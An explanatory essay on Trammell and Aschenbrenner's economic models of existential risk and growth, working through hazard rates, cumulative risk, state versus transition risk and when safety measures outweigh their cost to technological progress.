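# When Existential-Risk Measures Are Worth Their Cost to Technological Progress

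## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An existential risk is a danger that humanity will go extinct, or lose its welfare just as completely and permanently. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers can try to reduce these dangers by, for example, watching for new diseases, restricting what laboratories do, destroying weapons, or delaying a technology until people understand it better. Some of these measures slow technological progress, which can also be dangerous because progress produces vaccines, detection systems and the wealth to pay for them. A protective measure can therefore slow progress enough to make humanity less likely to survive, and economists have used growth models to study when that happens.

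Philip Trammell, an economist then at the University of Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, give one much-discussed answer in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft dated December 2024. They conclude that even people who care only about reducing existential risk "should often cheer technological advances despite their short-term hazards". In their view, such people should back risk-reduction measures today only when the measures are "sufficiently targeted" and their costs to broad-based technological progress are "sufficiently small".

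### Whom the claim addresses and what it leaves alone

Most people want technological progress for the income and medicine it brings. The claim leaves out those benefits and concerns only survival, over the whole of the future. If progress deserves protection even on that ground, a person who also values income would seem to have one more reason to protect it. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, remark that concern for the short term can motivate slowing technology. Faster progress may raise the danger of the next few decades while lowering the total danger over all time, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably want a slower pace.

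Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that they offer no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their models, growth makes the world safer largely because a richer society regulates more strictly. They mention the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as a text that could be read as opposing severe limits altogether, and they say that their paper gives no reasons for that view. Their two other caveats are that developing a technology can itself be dangerous and that governments may set safety policy badly. Either can weaken or reverse the conclusion.

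"Broad-based" restricts the claim further, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about what they call a "sector-neutral" change of pace, in which all technologies speed up or slow down together. Commentators tend to overlook this restriction. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post on the paper, correctly separates broad deceleration from targeted regulation but closes by warning that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. That doesn't follow, because a result about all fields moving together does not settle what happens when one field, such as AI, slows and the others carry on. The result would apply to AI only to the extent that AI drives progress in other fields. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, similarly jumps from the danger of permanent stagnation to the conclusion that a pause merely lengthens exposure.

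The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states the claim more carefully. It finds that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and possibly high, and says that below this rate there is no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk. This allows for the possibility that technology is already growing faster than the safest rate, in which case a measure that slowed everything down a little could help.

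### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "existential catastrophe" to mean an event in which humanity immediately goes extinct or suffers a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare. A war that killed half of the world's people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. The models cover only catastrophes caused by humans. Natural ones seem far rarer. The draft cites a 2019 estimate that puts humanity's natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 per year.

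The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In their worked example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's rate at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a 2007 figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. This is an assumption, since nobody can measure the rate directly, but it is adequate for a small calculation.

Cumulative risk, written X, is the hazard rate added up over time. The probability of survival is e to the power of minus X, where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year for 100 years gives

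X = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and a survival probability of e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905,

or about 90.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 9.5 percent and not 10, because the danger of the eightieth year threatens only a world that has come through the first seventy-nine. At this scale the difference hardly matters. It grows as the risk grows: in a model of AI development, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39. Cumulative risk is thus not itself a probability, and it can exceed one.

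If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year for a thousand years, X would reach 1 and the chance of survival would be 37 percent. After five thousand years, that chance would be below 1 percent. If the hazard rate never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain, however low the rate is. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the rate drops towards zero fast enough for X to stay finite.

Cumulative risk is convenient to work with because its parts add. Suppose a safety measure removes 0.02 from X but delays progress in a way that adds 0.03. X then rises by 0.01 and the probability of survival falls by about 1 percent of its former value, so the measure has done harm. A break-even test compares the cumulative risk a measure removes with the cumulative risk its delay to progress adds. This test gives "sufficiently small" a definite meaning, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner attach no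 number to the phrase.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether delay adds to cumulative risk depends on how the danger arises. A family living in a house with faulty wiring runs some risk of fire every night until the wiring is replaced. This is a state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Replacing the wiring carries a transition risk, which comes from making the change, because the electrician may touch a live cable. In technology, the change is the development of something new. Putting the job off for a year makes it safer only if someone uses the year to find a better method, and the risk of fire continues in the meantime.

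The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and transition risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risk "step risk". The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects as examples of transition risk. A single technology can pose both risks. In Gan's model, state risk comes from operating an AI system of a given capability, and transition risk comes from training a stronger one. Spreading the same capability gains over more months adds months of state risk but does not change the transition risk. A full pause stops the transition risk for as long as it lasts, while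 the state risk continues.

People who disagree about slowing technology often disagree about whether state risk or transition risk is larger. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI itself. This was a large part of why he was wary of rapid progress in computer hardware. The EA Forum entry similarly infers that most of the total risk is transition risk. It associates natural dangers with state risk and man-made dangers with transition risk, and man-made dangers make up most of the total. This inference is doubtful because nuclear arsenals are man-made, yet the danger from them accumulates every year without any new invention.

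### Targeted measures and three kinds of cost

A targeted measure lowers a particular danger while leaving most technological development alone. A related, older idea is differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can work better than speeding up or slowing down technology in general. Supporting vaccine research while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens, for example, may well lower pandemic risk more than either general policy.

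Such a measure can have three kinds of cost, which arguments about safety often fail to distinguish. The first is the money spent on safety, such as inspectors' wages. The second is the consumption people give up by not using a technology that already exists, for instance when a government closes a profitable but dangerous kind of plant. The third is development cost, the technological progress that the measure delays or prevents. The condition that costs to broad-based progress be "sufficiently small" refers only to development cost.

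Two invented measures show how monetary cost can differ from development cost. The first is a worldwide network that tests sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, at 20 billion dollars a year. That is expensive compared with the estimate Trammell and Aschenbrenner report for everything the world spent specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, which is only about 100 million dollars. They think that figure is far too low as a measure of the whole sacrifice, partly because it omits the consumption people forgo under safety rules. Yet the network stops nobody from using any technology, and it hardly slows research. The second measure is a freeze on all research. Governments need some inspectors to enforce it, but they save their research budgets, so in money it may cost less than nothing. Consumption barely changes in the first year, because factories and hospitals keep working with what they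 have. The development cost, however, is all technological progress for as long as the freeze lasts. The freeze is preferable on monetary cost alone, but on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning the network is much the better choice.

In the model, regulating the use of technology is separate from slowing its progress. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and a government decides what share of that maximum to give up for safety, whether by paying for services like pandemic detection or by banning risky methods of production. Technology is assumed to advance at the same rate whatever the government decides. In practice, firms may stop researching what they expect a regulator to forbid, in which case a ban on use also slows development. How often that happens, and how strongly, matters a good deal for the claim, because the distinction between regulating use and slowing progress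 depends on this assumption.

Spending on safety can also draw money and skilled people away from science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) distinguishes a programme to slow science from putting effort into goals other than speeding it up. The second is milder, but it still slows technological progress somewhat if the effort would otherwise have gone into research. Even building the sewage network slowed progress slightly in this way.

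### The case for slowing down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner oppose the view that anyone who cares about the long term should want to slow technological progress. On this view, technology has created the means of destroying civilization, so developing more of it sooner seems to increase the danger. They trace the sentiment back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report published by the Club of Rome, an international association concerned with global problems, and they see it again in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call to pause AI development. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives this intuition the name in its title. Its example is the movement against nuclear power: demand for energy kept growing, and where the movement delayed reactors, people burned more coal.

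Recent proposals are narrower than the Club of Rome's, and the coal example counts less against them. Gan describes two from 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a monthly cap on the existential risk each leading AI company may incur, for example 1 percent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that slower gains in capability could add a year or two for safety research and testing. Neither proposes slowing progress in general. Whether their proposals would count as targeted depends on how much other progress would come to rely on AI in those years.

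### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method can estimate both sides of the break-even test. Growth models are useful mainly for showing whether slowing progress across all technologies raises or lowers cumulative risk, and under which assumptions. Models of delay deal with one dangerous technology at a time, and economists can use them to work out how long a delay is worthwhile and what must happen during it. In Gan's model, the answer depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much it reduces the hazard.

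Cost-benefit studies estimate, in money, how much a society should pay for a given cut in risk and how much it loses if science slows or AI arrives later. Statistical studies can show how much regulation has slowed innovation, if at all, though they cover ordinary rules against ordinary dangers. Case histories can show whether people kept to a safeguard or a halt, and what their field lost by it. Researchers have no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so they have to rely heavily on expert forecasts to estimate the size of the risks and how much a given safeguard would reduce them.

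## Growth models in which standing still is dangerous

### Technology without policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world that has no safety policy. They represent the level of technology by a single number, A, which always rises and grows without limit. The hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on A. It may rise or fall as technology advances, because a given level of technology can include dangerous abilities, such as engineering a pathogen, as well as protective ones, such as detecting that pathogen early.

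Since the world passes through each level of technology exactly once, one can add up the hazard rate level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the amount of technology gained per year, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years spent on each unit. Suppose the world has to get through a stretch of technology at which the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year. If that takes 50 years, the stretch adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If it takes 25 years, it adds only 0.05, because the world faces the same yearly hazard for half as long.

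This holds even while the hazard rate is rising. Faster progress then brings the more dangerous years forward, so people living through them would see the danger grow faster and could easily conclude that progress was lowering humanity's chances of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest in their slides that this may be an illusion, because faster progress also shortens the dangerous period and brings forward whatever comes after it.

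If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any pace. If it falls towards zero, but too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite, catastrophe is certain at the present pace, and a temporary burst of progress would not change that. A permanent increase in pace might, because it can make the hazard rate fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. So in this model faster progress either improves the chance of survival or leaves it unchanged, and someone who cares only about survival can prefer the faster pace without knowing which case applies.

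Permanent stagnation, the extreme case, fixes the hazard rate at its present level, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. Returning to a safer past would not solve the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower. Humanity would mostly have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialization and biotechnological dangers again, and after enough replays one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

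The argument applies to progress that the world loses permanently. If a measure holds technology back for a year and research then catches up completely, the world spends some time at a lower level of technology than it otherwise would have. This slightly reduces cumulative risk if higher levels are more dangerous at that point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about acceleration, noting that a temporary boost to technology raises cumulative risk whenever the higher level is more dangerous. So before counting delayed progress against a safety measure, one has to ask whether the field would make up the lost time.

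This first model gives no reason to expect that technology will eventually make the world safer. If technology has raised the hazard rate so far, speeding it up for the sake of survival relies on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their second model is meant to provide an economic reason to expect that reversal.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

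In the second model, A is the most that people could consume, and a planner, meaning an idealized government, chooses the fraction x that they actually consume. Consumption is

C = A × x.

The rest goes to safety, through spending or through bans. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. If technology rises by 1 percent and x stays the same, the hazard rate rises by about α percent. If x falls by 1 percent, the hazard rate falls by about β percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, which concedes a lot to people who worry about technology. Unless policy becomes stricter, every advance makes the world more dangerous.

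They also assume that β is larger than α. To see why this matters, replace x by C/A, which gives

δ = δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α).

When β is larger than α, a society can lower the hazard rate by holding consumption constant and putting all the gains from better technology into safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in the simulation below, doubling technology at constant consumption halves the hazard rate. If β were no larger than α, even this would not lower the hazard rate, and the society would have to give up almost all consumption to survive. The pace of growth would then make no difference to humanity's prospects. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how well money and restraint work against new dangers. History offers little evidence on that, because societies have made so few sacrifices specifically for existential safety.

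The planner wants people to have as much welfare as possible over time, discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, and counts welfare after a catastrophe as zero. Welfare in a given year is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

The curvature of utility, γ, describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1.5 the formula becomes u = 2 − 2/√C. At a consumption of 1, u = 0 and life is only just worth living. At 9, which is about today's level in the simulation, a year of life is worth 1.33. At 36 it is worth 1.67, and it stays below 2 however high consumption rises.

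Quadrupling consumption from 9 to 36 therefore adds only a third of a point to a year of life, while a catastrophe would take away all of it. This is why a rich society will give up more consumption for safety. Economists measure this trade-off with the value of a statistical life, which is what a society will pay for many small risk reductions that together save one expected life, or with the corresponding value of one extra year. In this example, an extra year is worth 4 times annual consumption at C = 9 and 10 times at C = 36, so its value rises tenfold, from 36 to 360, when consumption quadruples. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's ratio to 4 in their simulation, roughly in line with an estimate of 5 for the United States in 2019.

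*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* says that economic models with this feature seem consistent with the data, and discusses health care consumption in that context. But health care is a favourable case, because people buy it largely for themselves. Protection against human extinction benefits everyone, so no single buyer has much reason to pay for it.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

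The planner gives up consumption until the last bit of sacrifice costs as much welfare as it saves. In the model this means

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the discounted value of civilization's whole future. The left side measures what people gain this year if consumption rises by a small percentage. The right side measures the expected loss from the extra danger, which is the increase in the hazard rate multiplied by everything that a catastrophe would destroy. Rearranging gives the hazard rate that the planner is willing to tolerate:

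δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v).

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future is worth less, so the planner would tolerate a high hazard rate. The actual rate is below that level even without precautions, so the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rate rises at α times the growth rate of technology. Meanwhile, the tolerated rate falls as people get richer. Once the two rates meet, the planner starts giving up a growing share of consumption, which makes the hazard rate fall.

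A curve that rises and then falls in this way is an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution gets worse as a country develops and later improves, and the hazard formula closely resembles one that the economist Nancy Stokey used for pollution in 1998. For existential risk there is an additional difficulty. A society can recover from a period of pollution, but the hazard rate has to fall fast enough for the total over all time to stay finite. Whether it does so depends on γ:

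- If γ is above 1, welfare per year has a ceiling, so v has one too, at 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). Consumption keeps growing exponentially, which makes C^(1−γ) shrink exponentially. The hazard rate then falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and its sum is finite.
- If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain even though each year is safer than the one before.
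- If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of extra consumption, and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant. Catastrophe is again certain.

The discount rate does not appear in this condition. An impatient planner values the future less and tolerates more danger at every point, but in the long run the hazard rate falls just as fast. So survival requires only that the government respond properly to the wishes of increasingly rich citizens, even if it does not care about people thousands of years from now. That is still demanding, and policy failure is one of the main reasons the argument could be wrong.

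Expectations strengthen the effect. If the planner learns that growth will be faster in future, v rises immediately, and stricter safety policy becomes worthwhile before anyone is richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The studies they cite infer γ from how people time their consumption, price risky assets and decide how much to work. Applying those estimates to decisions about extinction is a large extrapolation, and they acknowledge that they concentrate on values above 1 partly because these generate the important results. If γ were below 1, catastrophe would be certain, so faster progress could no longer improve the odds of survival but could make the catastrophe happen much sooner. A society that stagnated at a low level of technology, with a very low hazard rate, might last for a very long time. Someone who cares about how long humanity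 lasts, and not only about whether it survives indefinitely, could then reasonably prefer stagnation.

Growth can also be too slow, even if it never stops. If technology grows as a power of time, t^k, instead of by a constant percentage each year, then with the simulation's parameters humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if k exceeds 5.

The general pattern does not depend on the exact hazard formula. In their appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, for a wide class of formulas and γ above 1, faster progress lowers cumulative risk whenever cumulative risk is finite. One alternative formula models safety as a series of redundant safeguards that may fail independently. With the simulation's values, the hazard rate then falls by 1 percent a year in the long run instead of 0.4 percent. With other formulas, the best policy eventually stops consumption from growing while technology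 continues to advance. The argument for faster technological progress is therefore compatible with an end to growth in consumption.

### The simulation and its slow decline in risk

In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and both technology growth and the discount rate at 2 percent a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. They choose the remaining parameters so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall around year 100. The chance of survival from today onward is then about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43.

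Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked some of the values behind the 65 percent partly to make the curve easy to see, so it is not a forecast. They describe the present as a possible "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a uniquely dangerous period that humanity has to get through once. Their equations imply that this period lasts for centuries in the simulation. Only about 3 percent of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the hazard rate peaks, and the rest comes as it declines. In the long run the rate halves about every 170 years, and in year 400 (2349) it is still nearly half of what it is today. By then people give up about 97 percent of what they could consume, although they still consume around sixteen times as much as people do now.

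The planner in the simulation spends nothing on existential safety until the hazard rate peaks, which is unrealistic, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. They show that a formula in which the very first precautions are extremely effective gives a smoother curve. Spending then starts while the hazard rate is still rising, and the long-run behaviour stays the same.

The value of β raises a harder problem. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a 2024 estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who suggest that 400 billion dollars of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the probability of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. That would remove more than 5 percent of the risk for about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption, which implies a β above 86. The simulation uses 2, and they cite the larger figure only to show that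 safety spending has diminishing returns. But with β set to 87 and the other numbers unchanged, the planner today would give up about 3 percent of consumption and hold the hazard rate near 0.005 percent a year, a twentieth of the assumed rate. So either safety spending becomes much less effective after the first cheap measures, or governments are very far from the optimal policy that the model assumes. Shulman and Thornley argue the latter.

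Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate a leap in which the world gains ten years of technology overnight. Skipping the danger of those years lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent. This is a small gain for such a large leap, and the chance of catastrophe is still over 34 percent.

### The break-even test in numbers

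We can run the same calculation backwards to find how much risk a delay adds, though this is arithmetic from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and not a result of theirs. If technology stands still for one year, starting today, the world spends an extra year at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, and everything afterwards happens a year late. The standstill adds about 0.001 to cumulative risk, so a safety measure that causes it must remove more than 0.001 to pass the test.

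| Change, starting today | Effect on cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 65.0% |
| Technology leaps ten years ahead | −0.011 | 65.7% |
| Technology stands still for one year | +0.001 | 64.9% |
| Growth slows permanently from 2.00 to 1.98 percent | +0.0044 | 64.7% |
| Growth slows permanently from 2 to 1 percent | +0.43 | 42% |
| Technology stands still permanently | unlimited | 0% |

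The two rows for slower permanent growth assume that the planner chooses the same policy at each level of technology as before. In the full model the loss would be somewhat larger, because a future with slower growth is worth less and the planner would protect it less strictly. Even without that effect, a permanent cut of only 0.02 percentage points in the growth rate does more than four times as much damage as stopping all progress for a year.

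The formula for X divides the hazard rate by the speed of progress, so a measure that lowers the hazard rate by 1 percent at every level of technology exactly offsets a permanent 1 percent slowdown in progress, from 2.00 to 1.98 percent a year. For a temporary measure, multiplying the fraction of the hazard it removes by the number of years it lasts gives roughly the delay it would offset. A measure that removes a tenth of the hazard for ten years offsets a delay of about one year. The programme that Shulman and Thornley describe would, on their figures, offset a delay of about half a year. It would be surprising if disease monitoring and similar work delayed technology as a whole by anything close to that.

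Today's hazard rate cancels out of this rule. If the rate were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, losing a year of progress would do ten times as much harm, but removing a tenth of the danger would also do ten times as much good. People who disagree about the size of the danger could therefore still agree on whether a measure passes the test, provided they agree on what fraction of the danger it removes. The rule covers only state risk. If developing new technology is itself dangerous, a delay may do less harm than the rule implies, or even help.

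In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology grows at the same rate however strict the planner is, so no safety measure slows progress. They show that losing progress lowers the chance of survival, and infer that protective measures should not slow progress much. That inference is reasonable, but they have not modelled a government that must choose between safety measures and progress. Such a government might well delay some safety measures until it was richer, or prefer those that leave research alone, but the model cannot be used to calculate how far it should do either.

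### From directed research to a safest speed

An earlier model did include a cost of this kind. In the first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone at Columbia University in 2019, people work either as scientists or as ordinary workers, and each group divides its effort between consumption and safety. A scientist who develops safety technology is not developing consumption technology, so protection does slow down part of technological progress. The hazard rate is

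δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where H is the total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls or more reliable locks on nuclear weapons, and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. The letter β plays a similar role to the one it has in the later model, but it now applies to safety goods.

The outcome depends on the difference ε − β, which Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect of existential risk. It determines whether risk rises or falls when consumption and safety grow in the same proportion. If the difference is negative, the world becomes safer as the economy grows, even if the share of effort devoted to safety does not increase. If it is positive, a society that keeps that share fixed faces a hazard rate that grows without limit. When the difference is moderately positive, a planner who shifts enough people into safety can still make risk rise and then fall, as in the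 Kuznets curve. If the difference is too large and research yields diminishing returns too quickly, no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe, a possibility mentioned in the abstract of the 2019 version.

Aschenbrenner (2020) retained the inverted U and concluded that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. Popular versions stated the conclusion more confidently. Aschenbrenner's essay based on the paper, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, contains the line "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the essay's explanation that people who get rich sooner also start placing a higher value on life sooner, which shrinks the area under the risk curve. That explanation is fair for the moderate case, but it omits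 that the outcome depends on the scale effect.

According to *Summary*, a post on his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a time of perils, but he had a more basic objection to it. He objected that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while in practice the most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less would not necessarily reduce those dangers.

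Trammell joined as an author for the 2024 version, which rebuilt the model. It dropped directed research, treated technology as a path that policy cannot change, and made the hazard rate rise directly with technology. These changes only partly meet Thorstad's criticism, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they meet it fully. The planner can still push the hazard rate as close to zero as desired by giving up enough consumption, whether through bans or through spending on safety. That may be possible for a dangerous industrial process, but it is harder to believe for a recipe that a small group could follow in secret, unless detection and defence become good enough to stop them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that numerical estimates from the older model agree in direction with their new results. In that model, growth ultimately comes from population, because more people produce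 more ideas, so an acceleration means faster population growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner narrowed their stated result at about the same time. Two abstracts exist for the 2024 working paper. In one, they write that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the other, and in the December 2024 draft, they restrict this claim to a "sector-neutral acceleration".

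In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate at which risk is lowest, rather than asking whether acceleration lowers risk. They criticize a growing literature that assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. They also say progress can reduce risk indirectly, by bringing technological solutions sooner and by bringing forward the time when a richer society pays for safety. The earlier simulation relied only on the second effect, because its technology became steadily more dangerous at any given x.

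2PM quotes a passage from the body of this version that explains how a safest speed can arise. Moving quickly shortens the world's exposure to existing dangers, but it also increases the danger from developing new technology if running many risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. At some speed the two effects balance. According to the passage, that speed can be finite, but it is always above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

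The advice to back only "sufficiently targeted" measures that slow broad progress only slightly comes from the conclusion of the December 2024 draft. Neither the 2024 abstract nor the 2025 one contains it, so its absence from the newer abstract is no sign that Trammell and Aschenbrenner have withdrawn it. Under the new framing, though, the advice applies only if technology is growing more slowly than the safest speed, because only then does a protective measure have to make up for a small loss of progress. The 2025 abstract gives no figure for that speed, so it does not show whether technology is now growing faster or slower than that.

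## Where the growth argument stops holding

The argument for speed has so far relied on state risk, which adds up to less the sooner the world leaves the dangerous state. If most of the danger comes from developing new technology instead, waiting adds little risk, and the argument's premise fails.

### Danger that comes from development

To allow for transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to their hazard formula:

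δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

As before, Ȧ is the amount of technology gained per year. The new exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the yearly danger responds to speed. At ζ = 0 the formula covers only state risk. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, but the world also gets through each stretch of technology in half the time, so the two effects cancel. Adding up the hazard level by level, with no safety policy, gives

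X = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. A value above 1 means that risky experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, perhaps because the same few experts have to watch all of them.

The best-known model of this kind is the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016. Nearly every new idea in it is harmless and makes people richer, but each carries a small chance of disaster. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, α is −1 and ζ is 1, so a 1 percent advance in technology always carries the same danger, however quickly it comes. Moving from one level of technology to a higher one adds δ̄ times the logarithm of their ratio to cumulative risk. If δ̄ is 0.1, quadrupling technology adds about 0.14, which is a 13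 percent chance of catastrophe, whether it takes fifty years or five hundred. Slowing down therefore doesn't reduce the risk of reaching a given level of technology, but stopping avoids the risk from any further advances.

With γ above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops advancing technology. For δ̄ = 0.1 and γ = 1.5, the stopping formula gives 36 as the best final level of technology, four times today's level of about 9 in the earlier simulation. Beyond 36, extra consumption is worth too little to justify the risk of another round. Someone who cared only about survival would stop at 9, because standing still carries no risk in this model.

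Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that Jones's advice to stop depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ is above 1, very slow progress carries almost no danger per step, so a planner who values consumption would prefer it to stopping. If ζ is below 1, sufficiently fast progress also carries almost no danger per step, so the planner would prefer that to stopping. For survival alone, a complete stop is still the safest choice whenever all the danger comes from development.

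Safety policy moves the threshold. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β / (γ − 1),

which is 5 for β = 2 and γ = 1.5. The planner responds to faster progress with stricter precautions, so that at these values a 1 percent increase in speed raises the hazard rate by only ζ/5 percent instead of ζ percent. The table applies this to a short stretch of technology that the world crosses at twice the usual speed.

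| ζ | Hazard rate without policy | Cumulative risk without policy | Cumulative risk when the planner responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 0.57 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.66 |
| 5 | × 32 | × 16 | × 1 |

I would not put much weight on the threshold of 5, because the planner in the simulation takes no precautions until about 2049, so the threshold that applies today is 1. The model also requires β to be larger than α + ζ, since otherwise survival would mean giving up nearly all consumption. With β at 2, ζ could reach 5 only if α were below −3. Much of the margin therefore comes from assuming that precautions work well.

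The formula also assumes that many experiments can share the same safety effort. Testing wastewater for new pathogens does protect against ten risky projects about as well as against one, so it is cheaper to run the projects together, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the sharing, and they call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. Oddly, a higher γ lowers the threshold here, to 2 at γ = 3, even though it helped the argument about state risk by making rich societies buy more safety. Cutting consumption hurts more when γ is high, so the planner's precautions respond less to a rise in speed.

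Nobody has measured how much of the real danger comes from development, but people have argued over rough numbers. When Aschenbrenner asked for comments on his 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader suggested that faster growth might only mean drawing balls more quickly from Bostrom's urn, in which each ball is a new technology and a black one destroys civilization. The reader started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 percent chance of man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Removing the dangers that would disappear if growth stopped, mainly those from AI, left between 0.3 and 4 percent. Another participant replied that most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from technologies that do not exist yet. If today's risk is 1 percent per century and comes mostly from existing nuclear stockpiles and an already unstable climate,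 halting growth would lower it only to about 0.8 percent.

Both can be right, since the reader compared a whole century with and without progress, while the reply concerned the danger at this moment. Neither comparison settles whether to stop, because the risk during a standstill keeps accumulating. A 19 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.21. A permanent standstill would take about 21 centuries to accumulate that much at 1 percent per century, or about 210 years at the 0.1 percent per year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. So even if the world became perfectly safe after one dangerous century of progress, stopping would look safer for between two centuries and two millennia, depending on a hazard rate that people can only guess.

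A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made a similar point about state risk. If the risk is low today but further growth would raise it to a very high peak, halting growth might be better than continuing it. The commenter preferred to lower the peak by devoting a larger share of resources to safety while growth continues, and thought most people worried about existential risk were already trying to do that.

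### When protection keeps its own timetable

The growth argument also assumes that protective technologies speed up along with the dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which they do not. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time. Protection follows a fixed schedule, x = (1 + t)^−2, so it improves at the same pace whatever happens to technology. The hazard rate is the product of the two, and cumulative risk is

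X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1 / (1 − k), for k below 1.

At k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent; at k = 0.75, cumulative risk is 4 and the chance of survival is below 2 percent. At k = 1, the hazard rate is 1/(1 + t), which still falls towards zero, but too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite, so catastrophe is certain. An observer in that world would see the hazard rate fall every year and might well conclude that faster technology was doing no harm.

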